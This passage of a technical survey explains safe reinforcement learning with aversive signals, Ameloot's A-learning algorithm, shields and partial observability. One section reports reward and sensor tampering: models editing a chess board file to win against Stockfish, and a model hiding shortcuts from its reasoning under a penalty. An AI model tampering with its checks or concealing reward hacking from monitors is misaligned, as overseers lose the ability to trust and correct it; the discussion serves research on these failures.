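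Without deadlines, an agent can often comply by standing still. If the clock is removed from the grid task, always waiting is a strategy, just as the car in the earlier example can comply by staying parked. An agent that chooses freely among the permitted actions may still move, but moving is no better than waiting under the criterion. A single deadline would not prevent this, since the agent could meet it and then stop. On Ameloot's grid, a new deadline begins as soon as the agent meets the old one.

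### Rules about the past

Signals depend on the current state and action, so a rule about earlier events works only if the state contains a record of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* uses the rule that whenever a valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds. To apply this rule, the state must include the number of seconds since the valve opened, as well as whether it is open. Closing the valve is then in $\Omega$ while that number is below three. In the paper, such records are kept by a safety automaton, a machine that changes state as events occur and has some states marked as unsafe. The clock in Ameloot's grid task also adds a record to the state, which would otherwise include where the agent is but not whether it is late.

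Permissions that are set state by state also can't express some kinds of consistency. Skalse and Abate discuss the rule "always go in the same direction", which an agent can obey by always going left or by always going right. If the designer permits both directions in every state, the agent may go left in one state and right in the next. Forbidding one direction everywhere would rule out half of the acceptable behaviour. The designer can solve this by recording the agent's first direction in the state and forbidding the opposite one.

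Rewards have a similar limitation. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some sets of acceptable behaviours can't be specified by any reward function that depends only on the current situation. The usual remedy is again to add more history to the state. Ameloot allows infinitely many states, so the record can be as long as necessary, but only finitely many features, so the agent may not be able to see all of it.

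### Contradictory rules and unequal harms

Rules combine by union, so a designer can easily add one that makes the whole set impossible to obey. The storehouse robot with an allowance of 7 units, for example, cannot obey both of its rules. In formal verification, a set of rules that some system can satisfy is called realizable. A designer who has a model of the environment can test for realizability in advance by computing the safe set. If a start state lies outside it, either the rules contradict each other there or one of them is impossible to obey on its own. The contradiction may affect only some start states. A robot that begins 4 metres from the shelf can obey both rules, since four slow steps use 4 units of charge.

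An agent without a model can discover that the rules are contradictory only by failing. It tries one way of obeying them after another, and each ends in an aversive signal.

The designer then has to decide which rule matters more, and $\Omega$ contains no information about that. A late box, a flat battery and an injured worker all count only as failures. The union also does not record which rule produced a signal.

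One remedy is to rank the rules. Skalse and Abate describe a lexicographic objective for agents with several rewards. It compares policies by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. They prove that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function ranks policies the same way. A designer could treat aversive signals similarly, first finding the actions that the most important rule permits and then applying the next rule only among those. If the battery rule comes first, the robot may take five steps and arrive one step late, whereas if the deadline comes first, it may arrive on time and exceed its allowance by one unit. Ameloot's framework has only one set of forbidden pairs, so it would have to be extended to rank rules.

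### False alarms and missed failures

In Ameloot's model, the signal can't be wrong about what counts as a failure, because $\Omega$ defines failure. A real sensor can miss a failure or report one that didn't happen, and these two errors have very different consequences.

A-learning permanently rules out an action after a single signal, so one false alarm can do lasting damage. In state (5, 3), for example, the car has five metres free and a speed of 3, and braking is the only permitted action. If the crash sensor mistakes a jolt for a collision while the car brakes, the agent rules out braking, and (5, 3) becomes a blocked state. Braking is also the only permitted action in (8, 4), and it leads to (5, 3), so (8, 4) becomes blocked too. The agent also loses the option of accelerating in (8, 2) and of holding its speed in (8, 3). In total, the false alarm removes two of the agent's 45 safe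 states and two actions in other states.

If false alarms can occur anywhere, the criterion becomes impossible to meet. Suppose the sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off at each step, whatever the agent does. Every state-action pair can then produce a signal, so every pair is in $\Omega$ and no strategy can meet the criterion.

Occasional missed failures are less destructive. Ameloot's guarantees still hold if the signal is sometimes missing. If a sensor detects one collision in ten, independently each time, an agent that repeats the same mistake will get its first signal on the tenth collision, on average, so it learns late but can still learn. This is a reason to make the sensor less sensitive, unless every missed failure does serious harm.

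If the sensor can never detect a failure, the pair that causes it is not in $\Omega$, so the agent can keep causing that failure forever and still count as optimal. Ameloot observes that issuing fewer signals makes it easier for the agent to avoid them. In the extreme case, a broken sensor issues no signals, and the agent counts as optimal whatever it does.

### When the agent can interfere with the signal

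An agent may be able to break the sensor. The corresponding problem with rewards is called reward tampering, in which the agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of doing what the reward is for. With aversive signals, the problem follows directly from how the safe set is defined.

The car could also have a fourth action, which holds its speed for one step and switches off the crash sensor at the end of that step. Once the sensor is off, no action can produce a signal, so every such state belongs to the safe set. The fourth action is therefore permitted wherever holding the speed for one step doesn't cause an immediate crash. For example, a parked car is allowed to switch off its sensor and then drive into the wall repeatedly.

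In some states, switching off the sensor is the only permitted action. State (5, 4) was previously lost, but the fourth action, switching off the sensor, takes the car from there to (1, 4) without a crash, and the sensor is off by the time the car hits the wall. State (5, 4) now counts as safe, and so does (4, 4). In both states, braking, holding speed and accelerating are forbidden because they all lead to a crash that the sensor will detect.

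An agent can learn to tamper with its sensors without understanding what a sensor is. Learning removes actions that lead to aversive signals, so it never removes an action that stops those signals. On harder tasks, learning removes more of the legitimate actions, so the agent is more likely to be left with tampering.

Language models have done something similar when they had no legitimate way to succeed. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board position. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. These models were following an instruction to win, not avoiding aversive signals, but their situation resembled that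 of the car in (5, 4).

A designer can respond by putting tampering in $\Omega$, so that switching off the crash sensor produces a signal. This requires a second sensor that the agent can't reach, since otherwise the agent could switch that one off too. Giving the agent no actions that affect the crash sensor is safer, but the designer can do this only if they know which actions affect it.

A signal can also stop tracking the harm without any tampering, if it responds to evidence of the harm and the agent can suppress that evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms associated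 with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while characteristics of solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those characteristics are a good measure of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the grading could not use the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. Google's penalty was a number and an aversive signal is yes-or-no, but a yes-or-no signal attached to the same text would have had the same flaw, because an agent that took every shortcut without mentioning it would never have received the signal.

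## Learning by permanently ruling out actions

Removing hopeless states in rounds, as in the car example, requires a complete model of the task, but Ameloot's A-learning algorithm does not. When the agent tries an action that leads to an aversive signal or a blocked state, it permanently deletes that action for the features it observed.

### The algorithm

The agent stores a set $P$ of feature-action pairs. A pair $(f,a)$ in $P$ means that the agent may take action $a$ when feature $f$ is present. The set therefore defines a policy, and $act(s,P)$ stands for the actions that this policy allows in state $s$. A run goes as follows:

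1. Put every feature-action pair into $P$, so that $P = F \times A$.
2. Choose a start state $s$. If $act(s,P)$ is empty, choose again.
3. Choose any action $a$ from $act(s,P)$ and take it. The environment moves to some state $s'$ in $\delta(s,a)$.
4. If an aversive signal arrives, or if $s'$ is blocked, delete $a$ for every feature present in $s$:
$$P \leftarrow P \setminus (\varphi(s) \times \{a\})$$
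Then restart from step 2 with the reduced $P$.
5. Otherwise, continue from $s'$ with step 3.

Step 4 deletes the action for all the features in $s$ because any feature that kept it could propose it again. The test for blocked states extends the deletion from the action that produced the signal to the actions that led there. The restart is needed because the agent may be stuck in a region where every action leads to trouble. Ameloot gives the example of a robot in a pit, which someone may need to lift out.

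The algorithm never stops, but $P$ is finite and only shrinks, so every run has a last deletion. After that the run has reached its fixpoint, and $P^*$ denotes the pairs that remain.

A-learning has no step size, which Q-learning needs because it averages over varying rewards. In A-learning, one signal proves that the state-action pair is in $\Omega$, and no number of harmless repetitions can change that, so there is nothing to average.

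A-learning may choose at random in step 3, but only from the actions that it has not deleted. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead choose at random from the full set of actions with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, in case their estimates are wrong. An agent that did this forever would keep risking failure.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has three states, all fully visible to the agent, and every trial starts in state 0. There are two actions:

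| State | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay in 0 | go to 1 |
| 1 | return to 0 | go to 2 |
| 2 | aversive signal | aversive signal |

At first $P$ contains all six pairs. The agent moves between states 0 and 1 until it takes $b$ in state 1 and arrives in state 2. Suppose it takes $a$ there. It receives a signal, deletes $(2,a)$ and restarts in state 0. On its next visit to state 2, only $b$ is left. It takes $b$, receives a second signal and deletes $(2,b)$, so state 2 is now blocked. The next time the agent takes $b$ in state 1, it arrives in a blocked state and deletes $(1,b)$ without receiving a signal.

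The pairs $(0,a)$, $(0,b)$ and $(1,a)$ remain, and none of them leads to state 2. The agent needed two signals and three deletions to solve the task. If it chooses among the allowed actions with equal probability, this takes 20 actions on average, seven for each signal (including the action that produces it) and six for the last deletion.

Now suppose action $a$ in state 1 sometimes leads to state 2 instead of state 0. Two signals again block state 2. After that, the agent deletes $b$ in state 1 the next time it takes $b$ there, and deletes $a$ in state 1 the first time $a$ leads to state 2, no matter how often $a$ has led to state 0 before. This blocks state 1, so the agent also deletes $b$ in state 0. Only $(0,a)$ is left, and the agent stays in state 0 forever. The agent has made five deletions but still received only two signals, because it learned about states 0 and 1 from blocked states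 alone.

With continued random exploration, the agent in the first version would fail infinitely often, with probability one. Suppose that at every step, including after the fixpoint, it had a 0.05 probability of choosing uniformly at random from both actions. On each visit to state 1, it would then have a 1 in 40 chance of taking $b$ and ending up in state 2, where every action produces a signal.

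### Why strategies survive and failures stop

Ameloot's main theorem has two parts, which hold for every task, every start state $s_0$ and every run:

1. If $s_0$ has a strategy, at least one action for $s_0$ survives in $P^*$.
2. If at least one action for $s_0$ survives, then once the run has reached its fixpoint, no trial from $s_0$ runs into an aversive signal or a blocked state.

To prove part 1, let $\pi$ be a strategy for $s_0$, and suppose that A-learning deletes some pair belonging to $\pi$. Let $(f,a)$ be such a pair from the earliest deletion that affects $\pi$. The agent must have taken $a$ in a state $s$ with feature $f$, so $\pi$ permits $a$ in $s$. The deletion had one of two causes:

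- **An aversive signal.** Then $(s,a) \in \Omega$. But a strategy never permits an action that can produce a signal, by condition 2(b) of the definition.
- **A blocked next state $s'$.** By condition 2(a), $\pi$ permits some action in $s'$, so it contains a pair $(f',a')$ with $f'$ present in $s'$. This pair was still in $P$, because no pair of $\pi$ had been lost before. So $s'$ was not blocked.

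Both cases are impossible, so every pair of $\pi$ survives. By condition 1, $\pi$ permits an action in $s_0$, so $act(s_0,P^*)$ contains that action.

The argument applies to every strategy, so A-learning preserves them all. It also implies that if a start state ever becomes blocked, no strategy exists for it.

For part 2, suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ after the fixpoint and met a signal or a blocked state. Step 4 would then delete every pair of $a$ with a feature in $s$. At least one of these pairs was still in $P$, since otherwise the agent could not have taken $a$. So $P$ would shrink after the fixpoint, which is a contradiction.

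Part 2 is a weak guarantee by itself, because an algorithm that deleted every pair after the first signal would also satisfy it by leaving no start state with any actions. Part 1 rules out such an algorithm whenever a strategy exists. Together, the two parts guarantee that if every start state has a strategy, then in every run the agent will eventually act without failing.

### How many mistakes are possible

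The proof of part 2 also bounds the number of mistakes. Every aversive signal and every arrival in a blocked state deletes at least one pair, and there are only $|F| \cdot |A|$ pairs to delete, so these events can happen at most $|F| \cdot |A|$ times in total.

In Ameloot's navigation task on a 5 × 5 grid with $\tau = 9$, the target's offset ranges from −4 to 4 in each direction, and the clock ranges from 0 to 9. This gives 81 × 10 = 810 features, and with nine actions the bound is 7,290.

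A-learning can make at most 6,921 deletions on this grid, because it never deletes the 369 pairs in the strategy from Ameloot's proof, which acts only where the distance is less than the time left. Signals occur only when the clock is at 0, and only 81 × 9 = 729 pairs belong to that moment, so the agent can receive at most 729 signals. All other deletions come from blocked states.

The bound does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite, or on the probability of any outcome. But it limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen, so the last one may come after a million steps without a mistake.

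### Success without a strategy

If a task has no strategy, part 1 of the theorem does not apply, and the outcome can depend on luck. Ameloot illustrates this with a task in which the agent's first failure keeps it away from a state that would have spoiled its policy.

Suppose states 1 and 2 share their only feature $f$, and every trial starts in state 1. In state 1, action $a$ is harmless and leaves the agent in state 1, while $b$ leads to state 2 and produces a signal half the time. In state 2, both actions always produce a signal. No strategy exists, because the agent cannot tell the states apart and neither action is safe in both.

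The agent sooner or later takes $b$ in state 1. If a signal arrives, the agent deletes $(f,b)$, restarts, and then takes $a$ in state 1 forever without failing again. If no signal arrives, it continues to state 2, where it chooses between $a$ and $b$. If it chooses $b$, it also deletes $(f,b)$ and succeeds permanently. If it chooses $a$, it deletes $(f,a)$, the only action that could have kept it from failing. It then has only $b$, which eventually produces a signal in one of the two states, and the start state becomes blocked. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 3/4.

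Prompt restarts help in this task. Ameloot points out that if restarts sometimes came a few steps late, the agent could reach state 2 even after a signal and lose $(f,a)$ there.

### What sufficient exploration adds

Neither proof assumes that the agent explores well. In the three-state example, an agent that always takes $a$ in state 0 never leaves that state. It receives no signals and deletes nothing, so all six pairs are in $P^*$, and the theorem holds. But three of those pairs are bad, and the agent avoids failure only because it always takes $a$.

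Ameloot calls a run fair if it explores the task sufficiently. Fairness has several requirements:

- The run keeps restarting, even when nothing has gone wrong, and uses every start state infinitely often.
- If the agent meets the same state with the same $P$ infinitely often, it takes each allowed action there infinitely often.
- If the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, each possible next state follows infinitely often. If the pair is in $\Omega$, signals also arrive infinitely often.

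The agent controls only its choice of actions, and a random number generator is enough to make that choice. The other requirements concern the environment and whoever restarts it.

In the three-state example, the agent makes the same three deletions in every fair run, or the same five in the second version, so the remaining policy no longer depends on the agent's habits. Luck can still affect a fair run, since $b$ may produce a signal on the first attempt in the task with two identical-looking states.

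An unfair run can hide harm, as a broken sensor can. If the signal for some pair in $\Omega$ never arrives, the agent may keep taking that action forever.

### The cost of permanence

Ameloot presents permanently ruling out actions as an advantage because it guarantees a fixpoint. The guarantee depends on the assumptions that every signal is correct and the task never changes.

A single false alarm can permanently rule out a safe action, as with the car's faulty crash sensor. In the second version of the three-state example, where only $(0,a)$ survives, a false alarm about that pair would block the start state and make it appear that no safe strategy exists.

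A-learning can adapt to a new danger by deleting more pairs, but it cannot adapt when a danger disappears. If state 2 becomes safe after the agent has learned to avoid it, the agent never finds out. This does not matter under the failure-avoidance criterion as long as states 0 and 1 remain safe. But if they later become dangerous, the agent will run out of actions, even though it could have gone to state 2 and stayed there.

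One remedy for false alarms is to require more evidence before discarding an option. Castellano and colleagues (2021) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with its own unknown rate of damage. They tolerate a rate of up to $\mu$. Each damage signal adds $\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}$ to an option's score, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin below the tolerated rate. Each harmless try adds $\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}$, which is negative. The agent discards the option when its score reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$.

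With $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a damage signal adds 0.69, a harmless try subtracts 0.054, and the threshold is 4.6, so seven damage signals in a row are enough to discard an option. If an option's true rate of damage is 5% or less, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever discarding it. However, bad options do more damage than under A-learning. If the rate is only just above 10%, the agent needs over 200 tries on average to discard the option and suffers more than 20 damage signals, whereas A-learning would have deleted it after one. The test also doesn't help in changing environments, because discarded options never return.

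In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) present a method that can later allow actions it had forbidden. The agent knows which transitions are possible but has to estimate their probabilities. A program uses these estimates to compute which actions are safe enough. It repeats the calculation every 1,000 episodes by default, so an action that looked too risky at first may be allowed as the estimates improve.

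The cautious version of this shield makes it hard for the agent to start learning, because it blocks actions with little data as well as actions known to be risky. An agent that always obeyed the shield might never collect the data that would show a blocked action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps. While this exploration continues, the agent can keep failing. A-learning avoids the problem by allowing every action until it leads to trouble, but this causes more failures early on.

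The shield also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. One test environment offers a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding road with some risk at each of its 100 steps. The final policy had a 40.1% chance of failing when the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, and zero chance when it looked 100 steps ahead. A-learning has no such limit, because deletions can spread back from blocked states over any number of steps, though each step back takes more trials.

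*Life, uh, Finds a Way* (Baranski and Tani, 2024) makes prohibitions temporary by design. When part of a plan fails, the agent avoids that part and similar ones until it has exhausted the alternatives, and may then try them again. This suits the paper's aim of reaching a goal once without any restarts, but would not suit a task in which each failure does harm, since the agent may repeat its mistakes when it runs out of alternatives.

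### Finding the action to blame

Deleting an action after a failure is useful only if that action was the mistake. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), the agent keeps a growing table of catastrophic state-action pairs that it must never repeat. Several agents can share the table, so that all of them avoid a mistake one has made. Each agent maximises reward using the remaining actions. If the table rules out every action in a state, the agent follows a default policy instead of restarting.

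Their method has no rule for blocked states. It assumes that someone tells the agent which action was the real mistake, for example after analysing the accident in a simulator. They illustrate the difficulty with a chain of states in which both available actions lead to the next state and the last state is unsafe, so the agent cannot avoid failure once it enters the chain.

A-learning can find the mistake without help, but slowly. With ten states in the chain, the agent has to delete both actions in each of the first nine states and then the action that led into the chain, for a total of 19 deletions. Only the first two deletions involve a signal. If an expert identified the mistake immediately, one entry in the table would be enough.

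Castellano and colleagues' Barrier Learner uses nearly the same backward rule as A-learning. Barrier Learner applies a version of the binary Bellman equation to one observation at a time. The agent permanently rules out a state-action pair if it observes damage or arrives in a state where every action is already ruled out.

Unlike Ameloot, they assume that the agent sees the full state and that outcomes have fixed probabilities. In the version they analyse, the agent can also test any remaining pair without first travelling to it from a start state. These assumptions let them prove that the agent finds all unsafe pairs in a finite expected number of tests, whereas A-learning's bound does not limit how long learning takes.

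### Learning about more than one action at a time

A-learning learns nothing about features that were absent when the failure happened. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, show how much faster learning can be when actions have something in common. In their model, each state-action pair has a score, a weighted sum of $d$ known characteristics, and is valid if the score is positive. The agent doesn't know the weights, but each attempt reveals the pair's exact score, which gives one linear equation in the weights.

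The agent doesn't try a pair if earlier equations show that it is invalid. Every mistake therefore adds an independent equation, and $d$ of these determine all the weights, so the agent can make at most $d$ mistakes. If ten characteristics were enough to describe the 7,290 pairs of the grid task, the agent would make at most ten mistakes.

The same model lets the agent reopen old prohibitions. If the weights change by at most a known amount between tasks, the agent can widen its range of possible weights by that amount and keep the rest of its knowledge. Pairs that it had narrowly ruled out become uncertain again, while clearly invalid pairs stay forbidden. All this requires the exact score, because from a yes-or-no signal, the agent would learn only whether the score was positive.

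An agent that generalises from a failure can also rule out valid actions. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a language-model agent that was searching for a security camera on a shopping site. It got an error because it didn't click the back button before starting a new search. It first described the mistake correctly, but when it condensed this into a lasting lesson, it left out the condition about new searches. The resulting rule was to always click the back button on a results page. This ruled out the valid action of opening a product.

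### Prohibitions in language-model agents

Agents built on language models often repeat actions that have just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested a small model on 24 tasks that required calling software tools. In the standard set-up, 31% of the model's failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failed call. When the program that generates the model's output blocked such repeats, the figure fell to 8%. Telling the model not to repeat itself had no clear effect on repetition.

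However, blocking failed calls did not help the model complete more tasks, and its success rate was 42% either way. Gumaan's block works like deletion without the rule for blocked states. It also lacks the guarantee in part 1 of Ameloot's theorem that a good action remains and the agent is still free to take it. A small model may still be unable to produce a good call after it stops repeating a bad one.

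Prohibitions can improve the results of more capable agents. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write machine-learning programs and explore many versions in parallel. They gave the agents a shared list of code patterns that had caused crashes, with fixes that had worked. For one agent, repeated encounters with known bugs fell from 46% to 7.8%, and gold-medal results in 90 runs rose from 22 to 38.

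The list reaches the model as part of its instructions, so the model can still ignore it. Storing lessons as text is generally less reliable than deleting actions. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent writes itself lessons after correcting a mistake. Of its corrections, 76.9% still worked when it met the same task a second time and 67.3% the third time, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for an agent that only retried. A-learning never repeats a deleted action for the same features, but only because its actions and features are fixed lists, which lets it remove a specific pairing of the two.

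## When the agent sees only part of the state

An agent in Ameloot's model observes only the features of a state, so states with the same features look identical to it. An action that is safe in one of them may be harmful in another.

### How features propose actions

Ameloot lets each feature propose actions independently and takes the union of their proposals, so a single feature can permit an action. He likens features to neurons, or small groups of neurons, that each represent one concept and link directly to actions.

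Under pooling by union, a strategy can assign action $a$ to feature $f$ only if $a$ is safe in every state that has $f$. This strict requirement lets the agent act without memory, because it can take $a$ whenever it observes $f$, regardless of what it observed before.

Ameloot uses the union of the features' action sets rather than their intersection because some features are unreliable, meaning that no action is safe in every state where they appear. Intersection would allow only the actions in the sets of all the features present. Suppose a robot has a feature for a lamp that flickers at random, and every action is dangerous somewhere. Sooner or later each action will cause a failure while the lamp is on, so A-learning will delete every action from the lamp's set. The empty set has no effect on a union, but with intersection it would leave the robot no allowed actions whenever the lamp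 is on.

### Harmless features that lose actions

Union has a cost of its own, which is that a feature can't veto an action. Suppose a robot can drive forward or turn, and it observes whether it is on carpet and whether there are stairs ahead:

| State | Features | Forward | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | carpet | safe | safe |
| landing | carpet, stairs | aversive signal | safe |

When the robot drives forward on the landing, it receives a signal and deletes "forward" for both features. Carpet is harmless, but it was there when the robot fell. From then on, the robot can't drive forward in the hallway either and can only turn. This over-blocking doesn't violate the failure-avoidance criterion here, but it would if the robot had a deadline for leaving the hallway.

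Under union, no policy based on these two features can allow "forward" in the hallway and forbid it on the landing, because any action that carpet permits in the hallway is also permitted on the landing. A policy using intersection could do this if carpet permitted both actions and stairs permitted only turning. But A-learning wouldn't find this policy, because it doesn't identify which feature caused the failure and deletes the action for both.

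A third feature can keep the action available. Suppose the robot also observes "clear path", which is present in the hallway and never on the landing. A fall on the landing doesn't rule out the pair of "clear path" and "forward", so the robot can still drive forward in the hallway. This works only because the actions each feature allows are combined by union. Under intersection, the robot couldn't drive forward, because "carpet" no longer allows it.

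Designers should therefore provide features that indicate safety as well as features that indicate danger. If safety depends on a combination of conditions, they may need a feature for that combination, which Ameloot allows. Ten yes-or-no sensors have 1,024 possible combinations of readings, and one feature for each combination would prevent all over-blocking among situations that the sensors can distinguish. But with two actions, the bound on mistakes would be 2,048, compared with 40 for an agent with two features per sensor, one for on and one for off.

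### Adding new features

Ameloot's Proposition 3.8 states that new features don't destroy an existing strategy. Take a task with features $F_1$, and add a set of new features without changing anything else, so that in every state $s$

$$\varphi_2(s) \cap F_1 = \varphi_1(s),$$

where $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are the feature functions before and after. Any strategy for the old task is then also a strategy for the new one. To prove this, assign no actions to the new features. The policy then permits exactly the same actions as before in every state, so it still meets both conditions of the definition. A robot with a working strategy can therefore get an extra sensor and keep the strategy.

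The proposition is about strategies, but a learning agent doesn't start with one. A-learning initially allows every action for every feature. If someone adds a feature for a lamp, a robot that had learned not to drive forward on the landing may drive forward there again whenever the lamp is on. Each new feature can cause at most as many new mistakes as there are actions, but an agent that keeps acquiring features may never stop failing.

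A new feature can also make an agent fail when its earlier success did not depend on a strategy. In the earlier task with two identical-looking states, an agent could succeed by deleting $b$ and repeating $a$ in state 1 forever. A new feature present in both states does not help the agent distinguish them, but it makes $b$ available again. If the agent then chooses at random, it has a 1 in 4 chance of reaching state 2, taking $a$ there and losing $a$, the action it had relied on.

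Starting new features with no actions would prevent new mistakes, but those features could then never help the agent. As a compromise, Ameloot suggests a rule that reintroduces reward. A new feature may propose an action only after the agent has observed that pairing the two is correlated with reward, immediately or some steps later. Aversive signals would still take precedence, and reward would only rank the actions that remain.

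### States that look alike

Sometimes no assignment of actions to features works, although avoiding failure is easy. Suppose states 1 and 2 have the same single feature $f$, and every trial starts in state 1:

| State | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2 | aversive signal |
| 2 | aversive signal | go to 1 |

An agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ never fails. But A-learning deletes $a$ for $f$ after a signal in state 2, and it deletes $b$ for $f$ after a signal in state 1. Once it has made both deletions, both states are blocked. If the agent chooses at random, both states become blocked with probability one, after fewer than four actions on average.

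This doesn't violate Ameloot's theorem, because the task has no strategy. Each action is harmful in one of the states that have $f$. Keeping both actions and choosing between them with fixed probabilities wouldn't help either. If the agent takes $a$ with probability $p$, it survives two steps from state 1 with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, so it is certain to fail eventually.

What the agent lacks is a memory of its last action. Replace $f$ with two features, or simply add them:

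- $g_1$: the last action was $b$, or the trial has just begun;
- $g_2$: the last action was $a$.

Now $g_1$ is present only in state 1 and $g_2$ only in state 2. One signal removes $b$ from $g_1$, another removes $a$ from $g_2$, and the agent then alternates forever. The agent without memory also received two signals, but it ran out of actions. Ameloot's framework requires the record to be part of the state, and his examples of features include events over time.

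Memory can also replace a missing sensor. If the car from the earlier example observes its distance to the wall but not its speed, it can calculate its speed from two successive distances. A drop from 8 metres to 5 means a speed of 3 metres per step.

A more general form of memory is the set of all states the agent could be in. As *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* explains, the agent can update this set $B$ without knowing any probabilities. After taking action $a$ and observing $z$, the new set is

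$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in B \text{ under } a, \text{ and } z \text{ is possible in } s' \,\}$$

In the two-state example, the set alternates between $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, so the agent always knows where it is. The update requires a model of the possible transitions, which A-learning doesn't have. The number of sets can also be very large. The car's 55 states form about 36 quadrillion sets.

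### How hard the problem is

Ameloot cites *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) as evidence of how hard partial observation makes such tasks. Chatterjee and Chmelík studied whether an agent in a partially observable Markov decision process, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, can achieve a long-run average of exactly 1 with probability one. If a failure earns 0 and every other step earns 1, this requirement is weaker than Ameloot's, because an agent that fails at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has a long-run average of 1 but never stops failing.

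Two other results are closer to Ameloot's criterion. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* covers the requirement of never failing. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, cover the requirement of eventually never failing again. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether an agent can meet each requirement with probability one, given a complete model with finitely many states:

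| Requirement | Agent with finite memory | Agent with unlimited memory | Is it enough to track the set of possible states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fail | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| Eventually never fail again | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | no |
| Long-run average of 1 | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | no |

"EXPTIME-complete" means that the problem is among the hardest solvable in exponential time, so no method is fast in every case. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. When the agent sees the full state, the first two problems take only polynomial time, and the agent needs no memory.

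An example from Chatterjee and Chmelík shows why tracking the possible states may not be enough. The agent starts in one of six states that look identical, two of which earn no reward. Every state can be entered by either action, so the set of possible states always contains all six. An agent that relies only on this set has to behave the same way at every step, and it keeps returning to the two unrewarded states whether it always takes $a$, always takes $b$ or mixes them at random. An agent that alternates between $a$ and $b$ eventually stops visiting them for good.

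The undecidability results depend on agents with unlimited memory, which nobody can build. But finite memory can still be enormous. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if any finite memory is enough for an agent to eventually stop failing in an environment with $n$ states, then $2^{6n}$ memory states are enough. For the car's 55 states, this bound is about $10^{99}$.

One advantage of the strict yes-or-no standard is that an algorithm can determine whether a partially observing agent can stay safe with probability one. No algorithm can determine in general whether the agent can stay safe with at least a given probability below one.

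Ameloot's strategies are much easier to find. Given a finite model, a computer can start with every feature-action pair and repeatedly delete any pair whose action, taken in some state with that feature, can produce a signal or lead to a blocked state. The procedure deletes at most $|F| \cdot |A|$ pairs, so it takes polynomial time, and the remaining pairs form the most permissive strategy if one exists. However, tasks like the two-state example have no such strategy unless somebody supplies features that record the past.

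Some processes are easier because the agent will, with probability one, eventually learn exactly which state it is in. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study such processes in *Revelations*. For two classes of them, they give exact algorithms that only need to track the set of possible states.

### Safety filters with limited sensors

Recent work on partial observation often uses a safety filter, or shield, which checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces it if it seems unsafe. Dividing the problem can make such filters practical. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* describes an agent on an 8 × 8 grid that sees only whether its square is ordinary, a dead zone or the target. The full grid has $2^{64}$ sets of squares, but a quadrant has only $2^{16}$, or 65,536. The method builds a separate shield for each quadrant, including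 the squares just across its border so that the agent doesn't lose track when it crosses. Splitting problems this way made it possible to shield environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

Tracking possible states works badly if the sensors make mistakes. Suppose a camera misreads whether the road is clear in 1 in 100 images, independently each time. If the road is equally likely to be clear or blocked beforehand, then after three readings of "clear" the chance that it is blocked is about one in a million. But "blocked" is still possible, so it stays in the set of possible states and the filter must stop the car.

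Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities to avoid this excessive caution. They use labelled data to estimate an interval for how often each misreading occurs. Their shield keeps a range of beliefs consistent with everything observed so far. It allows an action only if, under every belief in the range, a shield with perfect sensors would be likely enough to allow it too. In four case studies, including an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway, this approach and its variants were safer than earlier methods. However, the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, and the version that has it was too slow for the largest models.

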